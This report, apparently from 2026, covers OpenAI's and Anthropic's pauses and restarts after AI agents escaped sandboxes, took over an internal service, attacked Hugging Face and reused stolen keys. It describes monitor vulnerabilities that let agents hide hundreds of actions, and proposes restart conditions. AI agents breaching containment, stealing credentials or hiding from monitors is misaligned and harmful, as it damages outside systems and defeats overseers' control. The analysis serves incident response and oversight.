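OpenAI said after the October tests that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort or routes that the monitors would detect. Detectable routes are dangerous only if staff stop the run too slowly, as they did in September.

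On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

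Two independent teams can also help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, which suggests that its 10 are about half of all the flaws, or about 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, which leaves about four. The true number is likely to be higher, because both teams tend to miss the flaws hardest to find. Still, a developer learns more from this estimate than from a long list of flaws it has fixed.

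### Anthropic's narrower pause

Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. A week later, Anthropic disclosed the three incidents in which its own models had reached real systems. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some for longer.

A partner's mistake allowed the internet access, so halting tests in partners' environments removed the immediate danger without stopping the rest of Anthropic's work. Extending the pause to training also made sense. The company's own experiment had linked flawed training environments to simulated sandbox escapes, and a serious mistake in one test environment was a good reason to check the training environments for similar mistakes.

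On 14 August Anthropic said that developers would not need to pause its most capable models if they followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman wrote that OpenAI was slowing down because it had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety. Axios presented this as a public split between the two companies. Their actions differed less than their statements, because both halted the work they considered most dangerous and continued other work.

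| Pause | What stopped | Trigger | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first | Cyber evaluations | Agents had taken over an internal service | 5 to 7 July |
| OpenAI, second | Model use with code or internet access | The attack on Hugging Face | From July, lifted task by task |
| OpenAI, second | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | The attack, and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, second | Its largest planned run | The same | Until 28 August |
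| OpenAI, third | All training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | The escape on 20 September | Five to 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations | Models had reached real systems during outside tests | From 23 July |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | The same incidents, as far as the timing indicates | Several weeks, some longer |

Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, unlike in June, when a government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's broadest pause, in September, was also among its shortest because the company had a single known gap to close, whereas in July it had to rebuild much of its research environment.

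The triggers were all failures to contain the companies' own agents, so other cases from 2026 are better guides to removing an outside intruder.

### Recovery at Hugging Face and LiteLLM

The attack reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off access on 13 July, according to Dubach. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. It closed both paths the agents had used to run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials.

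Hugging Face could not use commercial AI models to investigate the breach because their safeguards did not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Instead, it ran GLM 5.2, an open model, on its own hardware and reconstructed a timeline of around 17,600 events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Using its own hardware also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company. A developer can prepare for the same problem by choosing a model for its investigators before a breach.

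The company found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, but this finding is only as reliable as the logs it is based on. Developers who downloaded a file between 11 and 13 July can also check the file by comparing its hash with that of a copy from before the attack.

OpenAI unintentionally provided a partial test of the recovery. When it sent Hugging Face the credentials it had found on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, so a thief could not have used those two to get back in.

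LiteLLM's maintainers paused releases after the March compromise and later resumed them. In October attackers used a key that nobody had revoked to publish another malicious release. The project had therefore restarted work before it had fully removed the attackers' access. Agents also used leftover keys to get back into OpenAI's package service on 19 July, but OpenAI had not yet noticed that earlier agents had stolen them.

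Staff can easily miss a credential. If an intruder could have read 200 credentials and staff have a 1% chance of overlooking each one, there is an 87% chance that they overlook at least one. Trying every old credential to see whether it still works would reduce that to about 10%, if the test catches 95% of the ones they missed. Testing all 200 might take an engineer a day, which is far less work than dealing with another breach.

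### Conditions for restarting

These cases support six conditions. None of them requires a developer to know everything about the breach.

1. **The old ways in no longer work.** Staff have tried every credential the intruder could have read, and have searched storage for keys and code it left behind.

2. **One failure is not enough for another escape or intrusion.** At least two independent barriers separate risky work from the outside. OpenAI's July repair closed one route, and agents found another within about a day.

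3. **The monitors catch past failures and new ones.** Replaying the incident is a useful minimum. OpenAI had done this after an earlier pause of a long-running model, when it replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. Because staff know those cases in advance, the developer should also have people who did not build the monitors try to evade them.

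4. **Somebody has timed a real stop.** The drill should include the automatic stop and the person who acts if it fails. OpenAI's September alert arrived quickly, but the run went on for hours.

5. **Suspect models stay out of use.** After an intrusion by outsiders, this means returning to a clean checkpoint. After an escape, the developer has to examine how it trained the model too, because a secure environment does not remove what the model learned. OpenAI set aside both the July and the September models.

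6. **Work returns in stages, under a written rule for stopping again.** The least exposed tasks come first. The rule names the assumptions behind the restart, and staff stop the work if one of them proves false, as OpenAI did in September.

A developer with a small breach could meet all six in a day. For example, if an intruder reached one evaluation server that held two credentials, staff could rebuild the server, revoke and test the credentials, and run a drill. A developer whose intruder reached the systems that manage every machine would need weeks, and should consider restarting some work elsewhere in the meantime.

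Stopping work should also require less approval than restarting it. The engineer on call should be able to stop a single run without asking, because stopping one by mistake does little harm. Restarting too soon can do far more harm, so it should need approval from someone who has read the evidence and is not responsible for the launch date. OpenAI planned to specify both roles in its revised response plan. On 27 June its on-call staff had advised that an evaluation need not stop, and in September it was unclear whether the run should have stopped.

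### Who checks that a company is ready

The strongest objection to all these restarts is that the companies judged their own readiness. Both were expected to sell shares to the public, as Axios noted, and delay was expensive for them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own safety leaders and makes recommendations to its management. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board also oversees safety, and the company describes this oversight as independent, but that committee is part of the organisation too.

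Outsiders had limited influence on the restarts. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to study the July attack. Their study did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged weighing the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators but stood by its conclusions.

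OpenAI also strengthened the researchers' work by sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice inviting them back to fill gaps they had pointed out. The arrangement was a good way to learn how the agents had behaved, but it could not show whether the August restart was safe.

METR later called for independent investigations into root causes and into whether a developer's planned remedies would work. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A 30-day full stop costs $366m in the earlier example, so a developer will rarely keep everything halted that long, and doing so would often be wrong.

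A narrower check would fit into most pauses. Outside engineers could watch the stop drill, try a sample of the old credentials, and attack the repaired environment for a few days. If this added three days to a pause covering 10% of the computing, and delayed the release by three days, it would cost about $17m, including $15m in lost time. For a developer that faces $500m of harm from a failed restart, the check is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of failure by at least 3.4 percentage points. The developer could reduce the cost by arranging the reviewers' access in advance, so that they can work while its staff are still making repairs.

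The reviewers' findings would matter to regulators, customers and the board, even if the reviewers had no veto, as long as the company had to publish them before it resumed its riskiest work. OpenAI named its conditions for restarting in September, during the pause, so outsiders could ask whether it had met them. But it restarted training on 1 October and didn't announce this until 23 October.
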